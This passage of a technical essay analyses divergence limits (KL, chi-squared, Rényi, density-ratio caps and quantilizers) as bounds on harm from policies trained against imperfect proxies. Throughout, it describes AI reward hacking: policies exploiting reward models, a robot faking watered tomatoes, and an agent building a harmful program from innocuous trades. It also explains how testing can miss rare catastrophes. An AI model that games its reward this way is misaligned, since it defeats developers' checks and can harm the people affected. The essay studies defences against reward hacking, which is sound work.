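To apply the argument to language models, Kwa and colleagues show that a model can make the required change through its next-token probabilities. The changed model raises the probability of every reply whose average return is above t, without changing the relative probabilities of those replies. The divergence between the original and changed models' replies is then the same as in the original proof. Penalising divergence over whole runs instead of single actions, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, does not avoid the problem.

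Suppose a bug in a deployed program causes losses that follow a power law, but the average loss is at most 2 whichever program the assistant writes. Some losses will be enormous, but the assistant chooses only the program, so no change in its policy can raise expected harm above 2. For a model that gives one reply and stops, the question is therefore whether the average harm of a reply, given what it says, is heavy-tailed across the reference's replies. An agent that can watch a loss develop and add to it has more control, so the relevant quantity is the average harm of a whole run.

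### Measurements of reward-model tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, but Llama's text is closer to what a real reference model would write.

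Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and Llama's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. If the reward had a heavy tail, the exploit would have required much less KL divergence. The search did not cover every sequence, so better exploits may exist.

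More recent work supports the finding for ordinary prompts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on such prompts. They also found that the tails grew heavier when a policy learned to exploit the reward model, but that this effect was smaller when a Rényi penalty replaced the KL penalty.

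Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check that such a fit was stable. Zhou estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for language models' replies. This index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. On the original 0-to-1 scale, the index was 0.9 or higher for all four models tested, which suggests very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the index was close to zero or slightly negative for every model. The replies and the classifier had not changed, so the apparent heaviness had come from the scale.

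A heavy tail can also have no visible effect within the range that developers test. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-N selection, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When the proxy's errors were clearly heavy-tailed, true quality rose and then fell as N increased. With one error distribution that was heavy-tailed but close to a Gaussian, quality was still rising at N = 512, the largest value tested, though the theory predicts that it would eventually fall.

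### Reward-model tails reveal little about harm

The 2024 measurements concern unusually high scores because their purpose was to find out whether a policy could exploit the reward model. Harm is at the low end of the utility scale. Even if a reward model gives no extremely high scores, the replies it scores could have consequences ranging from a minor bug to the collapse of a company.

Reward models also measure the size of a harm poorly. A difference in score reflects only how reliably people prefer one passage to another. People would almost always prefer a harmless command to one that loses a thousand pounds, and also to one that loses a billion. The two harmful commands could therefore get nearly equal scores, and the distribution of scores could look Gaussian even if the losses in pounds followed a power law.

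Evidence about harm has to come from the domain where the system acts. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns as a familiar heavy-tailed case, and warn that clipping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to avoid huge losses. Kruse and colleagues note that insurers and banks commonly model losses with the heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. They also use a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to a solar particle event as the reference in a worst-case calculation about spacecraft safety. A KL budget would not cap expected harm if either kind of distribution were the reference.

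*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm from language models by studying the severity of errors made by 21 open-weight models. The best-fitting distribution differs from model to model. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it is a stretched exponential, which normally counts as heavy-tailed. For Mistral-Small-4 it is an ordinary exponential, and for GPT-OSS-20B it is a power law with a cut-off, but these two fits use only 142 and 171 errors above the severity threshold. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the tail index between two models takes about 1,570 extreme observations from each. Severity ratings also don't measure consequences directly, since the same wrong dose could appear in a novel or in a prescription.

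Kruse and colleagues observe that when data are heavy-tailed, one usually can't tell from a limited sample which heavy-tailed distribution produced them. A developer who wants to use σ × √(2 × KL) therefore needs some reason, besides a good fit to past data, to believe that extreme harms are rare enough. A spending limit on the agent's account would be one such reason, because it caps the money the agent can lose.

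## Bounds that use the spread of utility under the reference instead of its range

A developer can replace the utility range with σ, the standard deviation of utility under the reference, by limiting the chi-squared divergence instead of TV or KL divergence:

loss ≤ σ × √χ²

In the catastrophe example, σ is about 1 although the range is 1000. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 therefore caps the loss at about 0.1 units. With a KL budget of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality gave a cap of 71 units and the two-outcome formula gave 1.6.

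### The proof and the worst policy

Write L for the density ratio P/Q and μ for the reference's expected utility. Averaging L × u under Q gives the average of u under P. Since L itself averages 1 under Q, L − 1 averages zero, and we can subtract μ from utility without changing the result:

E_Q[u] − E_P[u] = −E_Q[(L − 1) × (u − μ)]

≤ √E_Q[(L − 1)²] × √E_Q[(u − μ)²] = √χ² × σ

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The proof assumes that the policy never does anything the reference has zero probability of doing. Otherwise the chi-squared divergence is infinite, and so is the cap.

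The catastrophe lies about 1000 units below the average and has a probability of one in a million, so it adds 1000² × 0.000001 = 1 to the variance of utility. Ordinary outcomes add at most 0.21, which puts σ between 1.0 and 1.1. The worst policy has a density ratio that rises linearly as utility falls. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, this policy reaches the catastrophe about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as the reference, and loses the full 0.1 units.

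This limit leaves some room for useful training, since a model that solves 40 per cent of its tasks could improve to 44.9 per cent. To get a cap of 0.1 units from a KL budget, the developer would have to limit the model's success rate to about 41 per cent with the two-outcome formula, or 40.01 per cent with Pinsker's inequality.

### A safer reference helps much more than under KL

If utility has only two values, one for the catastrophe and one for everything else, the same bound limits the policy's probability of catastrophe, p, in terms of the reference's, q:

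p ≤ q + √(χ² × q × (1 − q))

| Reference's probability of catastrophe | Highest possible under a KL budget of 0.01 nats | Highest possible under a chi-squared limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.82% | 0.42% |
| One in a million | 0.16% | 0.010% |
| One in a billion | 0.080% | 0.00032% |
| One in a trillion | 0.052% | 0.00001% |

Making the reference a billion times safer lowers the KL limit by a factor of 16 and the chi-squared limit by a factor of about 40,000.

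The comparison slightly favours chi-squared, because a chi-squared limit of 0.01 is stricter than a KL limit of 0.01 nats. KL divergence is never more than ln(1 + χ²), but chi-squared divergence can be enormous when KL divergence is tiny. For changes to common outcomes, the two limits are fairly close. The KL limit would let the model above improve to 47 per cent, compared with 44.9 per cent under the chi-squared limit.

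### The general pattern

Cauchy–Schwarz is a special case of Hölder's inequality, which gives a whole family of caps. Choose any a greater than 1, let b = a/(a − 1), and let c be any constant. Then

loss ≤ (E_Q[|L − 1|^a])^(1/a) × (E_Q[|u − c|^b])^(1/b)

The first factor is a norm (a measure of size) of the density ratio minus 1, and the second is the matching norm of utility minus c. With a = 2 and c = μ, this is the chi-squared bound. As a falls to 1, the first factor becomes 2 × TV and the second becomes the largest distance between any utility and c. If c is the midpoint of the range, that distance is R/2, so the product is R × TV. As a rises above 2, b falls towards 1, so extreme utilities affect the bound less and large density ratios affect it more.

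The table applies this to two policies, with every ordinary outcome worth 0.7. The harmful policy raises the probability of the catastrophe to about one in ten thousand. The harmless policy leaves that probability the same as under the reference, but writes 44.9 per cent of its replies in a formal tone, compared with 40 per cent for the reference.

| Order a | Spread of utility | Harmful policy: norm of L − 1 | Harmful policy: cap | Harmless policy: norm of L − 1 | Harmless policy: cap |
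|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TV) | 500 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 49 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |

For the harmful policy, the cap at every order equals the actual loss. The harmless policy loses nothing, but its cap at order 1 is 49 units because TV would be the same if all the probability it moved had gone to the catastrophe. The cap is much lower at higher orders because a large rise in the probability of a rare outcome would have produced a much larger norm. Every cap in the table is valid, so a developer who can calculate several may use the lowest.

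### Raising the severity to a million

If the catastrophe has a utility of −1,000,000 instead of −999, with the same probability, it adds 1,000,000² × 0.000001 = 1,000,000 to the variance, so σ rises to 1000. The cap at a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 then rises from 0.1 units to 100. A policy that reaches the catastrophe once in ten thousand times does lose that much.

Every spread in the table above also rises by a factor of 1000. Any valid cap must include some scale of utility, which here is σ. σ is better than R because it accounts for rarity. The catastrophe's contribution to σ is its severity multiplied by the square root of its probability, so a catastrophe a thousand times worse leaves σ unchanged only if the reference reaches it a million times less often.

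### Tests can miss most of the standard deviation

Suppose ordinary outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3. Ten thousand runs of the reference will almost certainly include no catastrophe, so the developer measures σ as 0.3 and calculates a cap of 0.03 units. The correct cap is 0.1 in the original example and 100 with the more severe catastrophe, but the test results look the same in both cases. If one catastrophe occurs during testing in the original example, the measured σ jumps to about 10 and the calculated cap is ten times too high. An accurate estimate would take roughly a hundred million runs, enough to observe about a hundred catastrophes.

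The chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate. It equals the average of L − 1 under the policy, and for the harmful policy nearly all of that average comes from the catastrophe, where L is about 100. There is a 36 per cent chance that the catastrophe never occurs in ten thousand runs of the policy, and the estimated divergence is then about zero.

Methods that make training stable can make this worse. To estimate the divergence in their simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the top and bottom 1 per cent of values before averaging, because outliers distorted the result. This trimming is sensible for choosing the strength of a training penalty, but in a safety check it would remove every sign of the catastrophe, which the harmful policy reaches in only 0.01 per cent of runs.

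### Using a correlated proxy to guarantee an improvement

The chi-squared bound can do more than cap a loss if the developer knows how well the proxy tracks utility. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a positive number, across the situations and actions that the reference produces. Nothing in this definition restricts the proxy in situations that the reference never meets. They prove that

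true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are relative to the reference, and both standard deviations are under it. To prove this, they rescale the two rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has variance 1 − r², and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz step to that difference gives the result.

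With r = 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the square-root term is 0.044. If training raises the proxy by 0.1 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.063 of its own standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.02, the true reward could fall by 0.026. The developer can therefore measure the proxy gain and the divergence to check whether the true reward must improve.

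Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations,

true gain/σ_true ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This raises the guaranteed gain in the first case from 0.063 to 0.09 and lowers the possible fall in the second from 0.026 to 0.025. They set σ_true to 1 in training because it does not affect which policy is best, but a safety claim needs its actual value. A fall of 0.025 standard deviations is 0.025 units in the original catastrophe example and 25 units with the more severe catastrophe.

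The correlation can be as misleading as the standard deviation. Suppose a proxy equals utility on every ordinary outcome but scores the catastrophe as a perfect result. With the original severity, the proxy's true correlation with utility is about 0.29, but the correlation measured over ten thousand runs without a catastrophe would be exactly 1. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty weight proportional to √(1 − r²), so a developer who trusted that measurement would remove the penalty.

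### Chi-squared against KL in training

A chi-squared penalty should restrain training more than a KL penalty because it limits the density ratio more tightly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies that score highest under each. With a KL penalty of weight β, the density ratio can grow to about exp(reward range/β). Adding a chi-squared term to the penalty limits the ratio to about 1 + reward range/β. For a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

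In their main result, which is about learning from people's preferences between replies, the error in the guarantee again depends on the range. It grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, which they attribute to the standard model of how people choose. They also define chi-squared divergence as half the usual quantity, so a developer who used their value in σ × √χ² would get a cap that is too low by a factor of about 1.4.

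Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five environments. Two were the traffic and insulin simulations. The others were a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignores the political damage from restrictions, a chatbot trained with a small reward model and scored by a much larger one, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato appear watered. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, using the best weight for each penalty. Higher scores are better.

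| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Chi-squared did better in every row, but the difference is large only in the grid world. These penalties are computed over situations and actions across the whole run, or over whole replies for the chatbot. When the researchers compared only the situations, KL did better in the pandemic simulation, scoring −10.2 to chi-squared's −10.7. When they compared only the choice of action at each step, chi-squared scored −74.8 in the insulin simulation, failing as KL had. They prove that no f-divergence between action choices can guarantee an improvement in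 every environment.

The stronger evidence for chi-squared is that its weight was easier to choose. Chi-squared beat the reference at five of the nine weights tested on the chatbot, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat it at only two. In one of the five runs at the best KL weight, another language model preferred the replies to the reference's only 12 per cent of the time, while every chi-squared run scored at least 52 per cent. Ease of choice matters because the researchers picked the best weights using the true score, which a developer does not normally have.

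This method estimates density ratios by training a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference's. Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too little training, so some policies still entered situations the reference never meets. More training reduced this substantially. In the pandemic and insulin simulations they found no such situations, but they acknowledge that the network may have missed rare ones. They exclude runs that enter unseen situations from their worst-case scores and report how often those runs occur separately. No limit on harm applies in such situations, so keeping them rare is not enough to cap the loss.

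### Heavy-tailed harm and higher orders

Because σ can be finite when the range is infinite, the chi-squared bound also covers some cases in which a KL budget gives no cap. For the reference whose harm exceeds t with probability t⁻³, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 caps the loss at 0.087, however large a single harm can be. The two policies that raised expected harm by about 15 had KL divergences of only 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are at least 100,000 and 100 million. Unlike KL divergence, chi-squared divergence grows as the harm moves further into the tail.

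If the tail is heavier still, σ is infinite and the developer needs a higher order. For harm that exceeds t with probability t^(−k), where k is greater than 1, Hölder's inequality gives a finite cap whenever the order a is greater than k/(k − 1). When k = 3, the order must be above 1.5; when k = 1.5, above 3; and when k = 1.1, above 11. Below these thresholds, a policy can still raise expected harm by any amount while the divergence stays close to zero. The developer therefore has to know something about the tail before choosing the order.

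Rényi divergence expresses the higher orders on a logarithmic scale:

D_a = ln(E_Q[L^a])/(a − 1)

At order 2 this equals ln(1 + χ²). Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, and in the limit of infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A limit D at any order from 2 upwards therefore also limits the chi-squared divergence, and

loss ≤ σ × √(e^D − 1)

These divergences accumulate differently from KL over a long reply. If the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token in every context, then 1 + χ² for a reply of 4,096 tokens is at most 1.0001⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 1.51, and the cap is 0.71 × σ. Bounding only the average divergence over contexts is enough for KL but not here, because multiplying density ratios can make a few unusual contexts dominate the total.

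### A Rényi guarantee with a constant left over

Zhang and colleagues prove a different Rényi bound, which grows more slowly at large divergences. It covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. A θ of 2 corresponds to Gaussian tails and 1 to exponential tails, while values below 1 allow heavy tails, though not power laws. Let s be the smallest number for which exp((|reward − average|/s)^θ) averages at most 2 under the reference. Then, for a Rényi divergence D of any order above 1,

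change in expected reward ≤ s × (2^(1/θ) × (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where c depends only on the order and θ. Their proof limits changes in both directions, so the same formula caps a loss if we replace reward with utility. It stays finite for stretched-exponential tails, where a small KL budget allows an unlimited change.

The bound does not shrink to zero as the policies become identical. At order 2 with exponential tails (θ = 1), c is 4, so the formula gives 10 × s for two identical policies. With θ = ½, it gives about 335 × s. In the catastrophe example, s is about 72 for θ = 1, so the bound is at least about 720 units, even for an exact copy of the reference.

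The constant comes from the method of proof, and the chi-squared bound avoids it. For θ = 1, σ is at most √2 × s, so at an order-2 divergence of 0.01 nats the chi-squared bound caps the loss at 0.14 × s, while the formula above caps it at 10 × s. The formula gives the lower cap only when the divergence exceeds about 5.4 nats. The formula shows that limiting the Rényi divergence prevents unlimited changes in reward, but it is of little use for certifying that a policy close to the reference is safe.

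### Training on artificially heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether higher orders help in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, with a proxy reward from an even smaller model. As a stand-in for true quality, they used scores from a stronger reward model that was never used in training, which they call the gold reward. The original proxy scores looked light-tailed, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The ranking of replies stays the same, but a few high scores dominate training. For comparison, they also trained with the unchanged scores, a power of 1.

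The researchers trained with a KL penalty, which is order 1, and with Rényi penalties of every whole-number order from 2 to 10. Under KL with the heavier tails, the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Results at these higher orders were similar when the researchers instead made the reward heavy-tailed by adding random noise. When a policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, the gold reward again eventually fell under KL but not under the Rényi penalties.

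It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the order itself. All the main runs used a penalty weight of 1, and for any policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. The higher-order runs may therefore have done better partly because their penalty was stronger, and a KL run with a larger weight might also have avoided the collapse. The contrast between KL and order 2 is still encouraging, since it appeared at all three of the higher powers.

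The reported divergences are also weak evidence for a guarantee, because the researchers estimated them from only 16 prompts at each evaluation to save computation. At order 10, the estimate depends on the average of the ninth power of the density ratio, so a reply ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference counts a billion times as much as one equally likely under both. Missing a few such replies could completely change the estimate.

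## Limiting how much more often a policy may do anything than the reference does

A developer can also limit the largest density ratio directly, by choosing a number K and requiring that no outcome be more than K times as likely under the policy as under the reference:

P(outcome) ≤ K × Q(outcome) for every outcome

Capping the density ratio at K is stricter than the limits in earlier sections. The cap keeps the KL divergence at or below ln K and the chi-squared divergence at or below K − 1, but no limit on those divergences caps the density ratio of a rare outcome. With K = 10, a policy can reach the one-in-a-million catastrophe at most once in 100,000 times.

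### Why the range drops out

Let c be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_P[c] = sum of P(outcome) × c(outcome) ≤ sum of K × Q(outcome) × c(outcome) = K × E_Q[c]

If a policy takes each action at most K times as often as the reference does, its expected loss is at most K times the reference's, however bad the worst outcome is. The proof multiplies the limit on each action's probability by the loss from that action, so the losses must be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

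The result covers heavy tails for which the other bounds failed. If harm under the reference exceeds t with probability t^(−1.1) for t ≥ 1, its average is 11, and a Hölder bound is finite only if its order is above 11. Capping the density ratio at 10 limits the policy's average harm to 10 × 11 = 110.

To get a cap on lost utility, we can take the cost of an outcome to be M − u, its shortfall from the highest possible utility:

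loss ≤ (K − 1) × (M − E_Q[u])

In the catastrophe example, M is 1 and the reference averages 0.699, so K = 1.1 caps the loss at 0.03 units. If the catastrophe's utility is −1,000,000 instead of −999, the reference's average falls to −0.3 and the cap rises to 0.13. For a fixed K, the cap is proportional to how far the reference's average falls below M. This shortfall stays the same if the catastrophe is a thousand times worse but the reference reaches it a thousand times less often, whereas the standard deviation stays the same only if the catastrophe becomes a million times rarer.

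No weaker condition gives the same guarantee for every non-negative cost. If even one outcome has a density ratio above K, a cost incurred only on that outcome rises in expectation by more than a factor of K.

The cap can still leave plenty of room for useful training. A model that solves each of its tasks 40 per cent of the time could reach 100 per cent with K = 2.5, while its probability of catastrophe stayed at or below 2.5 in a million.

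### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy with such a cap, the quantilizer, in 2015 and presented it at a workshop in 2016. It ranks the reference's actions by proxy reward, keeps the best share s of them, and picks one at random in the reference's proportions. Discarding the rest makes each remaining action 1/s times as likely as it was under the reference, so K = 1/s. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, choosing from the top 10 per cent can raise expected cost at most tenfold, and from the top 1 per cent at most a hundredfold.

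The same cap applies to outcomes, because the environment can't increase the largest density ratio, just as it can't increase TV or KL divergence.

The cap limits each action to at most 1/s times its reference probability. The quantilizer gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1, so no policy with the same cap has a higher expected proxy reward.

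Taylor's optimality result also covers true utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true utility as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which covers everything the designer left out. The designer doesn't know the hidden reward, but knows that its average under the reference is at least −k. If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer guarantees

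expected utility ≥ average proxy reward of the best share s − k/s

For any policy that isn't a quantilizer, some hidden reward consistent with the designer's knowledge lowers the policy's utility to some quantilizer's guarantee or below. Some quantilizer therefore always has the best guarantee, but the designer still has to choose s.

Suppose that in the catastrophe example, the reference spreads the utility of ordinary outcomes evenly between 0.4 and 1, and the proxy equals utility on those outcomes but scores the catastrophe as a perfect result. The hidden reward is then −1000 for the catastrophe and zero otherwise, so k = 0.001.

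| Share kept, s | Average proxy reward | Expected hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.699 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.01 | 0.960 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.02 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.1 | 0.897 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 1 | About 0 |

The best share is about 0.06. Below that, the proxy can increase only a little more, while the hidden loss keeps growing in proportion to 1/s. With the more severe catastrophe, k is about 1 and the best share is s = 1, which means copying the reference exactly.

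### Two policies at 2.3 nats

A quantilizer with s = 0.1 has a density ratio of 10 on everything it keeps, so its KL divergence from the reference is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. It reaches the catastrophe at most once in 100,000 times. By the two-outcome formula, a policy with the same KL divergence but no cap on its density ratio could reach the catastrophe 20 per cent of the time, about 20,000 times the quantilizer's limit.

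A developer who knew only the quantilizer's KL divergence could not rule out the second policy. The next table shows what the developer could conclude about the quantilizer from each measure of its distance from the reference.

| What the developer knows | Highest possible probability of catastrophe | Cap on loss |
|---|---|---|
| TV is 0.9 | 90% | 900 |
| KL divergence is 2.3 nats | 20% | 204 |
| Chi-squared divergence is 9 | 0.3% | About 3 |
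| No density ratio exceeds 10 | 0.001% | 0.71 |

In the last row, the catastrophe accounts for only about 0.01 units. The other 0.7 covers the case where the policy makes ordinary results worthless, which a quantilizer with a reasonable proxy would not do.

### Building one

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests best-of-N selection from a generative model as a simple approximation, with a cap of K = N. This method can return a catastrophic reply only if at least one of the N draws is catastrophic, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability that a single draw from the reference is catastrophic. The same argument applies to every other reply, so the developer doesn't have to estimate any density ratios.

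The post expresses doubt that this helps much, because whatever makes the policy more capable also weakens its guarantee. Suppose the reference solves a problem in quantum chemistry once in a million attempts. A policy that solves it reliably needs a K of nearly a million, which puts the cap on the probability of catastrophe close to 100 per cent. A commenter replies that quantilizers are for tasks that need little filtering, where they can be safer than a system that does not start from a trusted model. Both points seem right. The method suits a reference that already succeeds fairly often, but it can't safely produce abilities that the reference almost never shows.

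Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since K = 1000 means generating a thousand replies and discarding 999. Training a network to produce the selected replies directly would take less, but the network would only approximate the quantilizer, and its density ratio on some rare reply could be far above the cap. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training quantilizers an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description seems too pessimistic for systems that write single replies, where best-of-N is easy to run, but fair for agents that act over many steps.

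### Hidden benefits can undo the guarantee

Capping the density ratio at k limits the policy's expected loss to k times the reference's. If the reference's expected loss is infinite, the bound is infinite too. If the reference imitates careful people imperfectly, its rare errors add to its expected loss. The developer also has to know that expected loss, and cannot learn it from ten thousand trials without a catastrophe.

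The original guarantee also assumes that the hidden reward is never positive. The formula for lost utility no longer contains the lowest possible utility, but it still contains the highest, M. Carey shows that if the hidden reward can be positive, up to some limit b, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further b × (1 − s)/s. With s = 0.1, a hidden benefit of up to 1 unit lowers the guarantee by 9 units. The hidden reward could then average near zero because benefits of nearly 1 unit offset equally large average harms, and the quantilizer might multiply the harms by ten while discarding the benefits.

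Now suppose the hidden reward has no upper limit but never falls below −b. A policy that maximises the proxy loses at most b to the hidden reward, and a policy that copies the reference loses at most k on average. A quantilizer's guarantee is no better than the better of these two policies' guarantees. In the worst case, every action it keeps has a hidden reward of −b and all the hidden benefits belong to actions it has discarded, so it is guaranteed only its average proxy reward minus b. The maximiser is guaranteed at least as much, because its proxy reward is at least as high and it also loses at most b.

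If the hidden reward is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation of the reference guarantees a limit on the loss. Suppose the reference chooses between two actions equally often, and a new policy chooses the first 51 per cent of the time. If the hidden reward is −1,000,000 for the first action and +1,000,000 for the second, the average is zero under the reference and −20,000 under the new policy, even though the largest density ratio is only 1.02. Replacing one million with a larger number can make the loss as large as we like, and Carey's proof uses the same construction for every policy that differs from the reference.

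This case may be common for agents with wide influence, since their ordinary decisions can have very good or very bad long-term effects. MIRI's list of known weaknesses of quantilizers includes references whose ordinary actions have extreme expected utilities. The guarantee is more plausible for a narrow task where the designer can argue that the proxy never scores an action far below its true utility.

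A partial remedy exists if the developer can limit the average hidden benefit and the average hidden cost separately, not just their difference. A policy whose density ratios all lie between 1/K and K keeps at least 1/K of the benefits and incurs at most K times the costs, so its loss is finite. A quantilizer can't meet this condition because it assigns zero probability to most of the reference's actions.

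### Caps multiply over repeated choices

If each choice has a cap of K, a sequence of T choices has a cap of K^T. With s = 0.1, the cap on each choice is 10, so a sequence of six choices can become a million times as likely, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million catastrophe certain. A cap of only 1.001 on each token still allows a 4,096-token reply to become about 60 times as likely.

Taylor illustrates the danger with an agent that buys or sells one share every minute. The reference decides each trade by a coin toss, so the agent can make no single choice more than twice as likely. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the result as a program after a million minutes, the agent could spell out a harmful program that the reference would produce with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

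If the harm from each choice does not depend on the other choices, the caps do not multiply. The expected total harm is at most K times the reference's, because the inequality holds for each choice separately. The trading example breaks this assumption, since all the harm comes from the combination of choices.

A developer can avoid the assumption by quantilizing whole sequences. Drawing ten complete replies and keeping one gives K = 10 regardless of their length. This works for text that has no effect until someone uses it. But an agent cannot run ten versions of a bank transfer and keep the best, so it would need a reliable simulation.

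### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three small control tasks with flawed proxies. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a simulated hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as undesirable. Carey trained networks to imitate either all the human demonstrations or only those with the highest proxy reward.

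Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true scores. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization beat the baselines, but only on the hopping task did a quantilizer, the one using the top 1 per cent of demonstrations, do substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only task that matched the theory in having a hidden reward that was never positive. These results do not test the theorem directly, because the networks only approximated true quantilizers.

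### The same guarantee in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. It compares the published result when a person contributes their data with the result when they do not. In the (ε, δ) version, every set of possible results S must satisfy

Pr(S with the data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two cases exchanged. If δ is zero, this is a density-ratio cap of K = e^ε in both directions. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, use it to show that joining a study multiplies a person's expected cost by at most e^ε. A footnote adds that the cost must be non-negative. They report that researchers have used values of ε from 0.01 to 7, which correspond to caps from 1.01 to about 1,100.

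Kohli and Tschantz (2023), in *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy*, show how the multiplicative claim fails when utility can have either sign. In their example, a committee harasses John, a screenwriter, if a noisy count of political dissidents is above zero. With e^ε = 2, John's chance of being left alone is 1/7 in one case and 2/7 in the other. If peace is worth 2 and harassment 0, his expected utility doubles from 2/7 to 4/7, as the bound allows. Subtracting 1 from both utilities does not change his preferences, but his expected utilities become −5/7 and −3/7, which violates the bound because −3/7 is greater than twice −5/7. Subtracting 2/7 instead gives expected utilities of 0 and 2/7, so the bound would fail with any finite factor in place of 2.

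The additive term δ brings the range back even for non-negative costs. *Online Learning via the Differential Privacy Lens* (2017) proves that for a quantity between 0 and F, the expected value in one case is at most e^ε times the expected value in the other, plus δ × F. Applied to the shortfall M − u, this gives

loss ≤ (K − 1) × (M − E_Q[u]) + δ × R

With K = 1, the condition is that TV is at most δ, and the formula becomes R × TV. With δ = 0, the formula becomes the density-ratio bound. Kohli and Tschantz prove a version in which the range multiplies the whole expression and δ is also multiplied by the number of possible consequences. That last factor is unnecessary. It arises because they apply the privacy condition to each consequence separately, which adds δ each time. Applying the condition to the event "cost exceeds t", as in the proof of the total-variation bound, adds δ only once.

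A similar δ appears when a developer checks a density-ratio cap by sampling. Suppose ten thousand replies from the policy all have density ratios below 10. With 95 per cent confidence, the policy exceeds that ratio at most about 0.03 per cent of the time, so δ is 0.0003. The extra term is 0.3 units in the catastrophe example, and 300 units if the catastrophe has a utility of −1,000,000. Best-of-N selection avoids this term because its method of choosing a reply guarantees the cap.

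## Choosing a utility floor, checking the inputs and stating the guarantee

Most caps on lost utility need a figure for the worst possible outcome. The easiest way to get one is to choose a floor F and treat every utility below it as equal to F, which practitioners call clipping. If M is the highest possible utility, clipped utility has a range of M − F, so

loss of clipped utility ≤ (M − F) × TV

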